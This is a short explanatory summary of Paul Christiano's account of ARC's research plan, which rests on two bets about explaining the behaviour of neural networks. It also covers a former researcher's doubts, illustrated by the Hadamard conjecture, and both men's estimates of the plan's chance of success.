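In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. People are often surprised by the result of a calculation or simulation, but they have nearly always managed to understand it eventually. The second is that finding explanations for the behaviour of neural networks is practical, which he gives a less than 50% chance. Mathematicians have both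 found and explained thousands of patterns by hand, so he hopes that methods powerful enough to find more complex patterns in training can also explain them.

The history of mathematics gives only limited support to the second bet. Mathematicians choose their problems and may prefer ones they can make progress on, whereas training selects for whatever improves the score. Mathematics also has awkward cases, such as the Hadamard conjecture. It says that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Most mathematicians expect it to be true, but the former ARC researcher and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it, even an informal one.

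Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The former researcher put the chance at practically zero. Christiano thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within six to twelve months.
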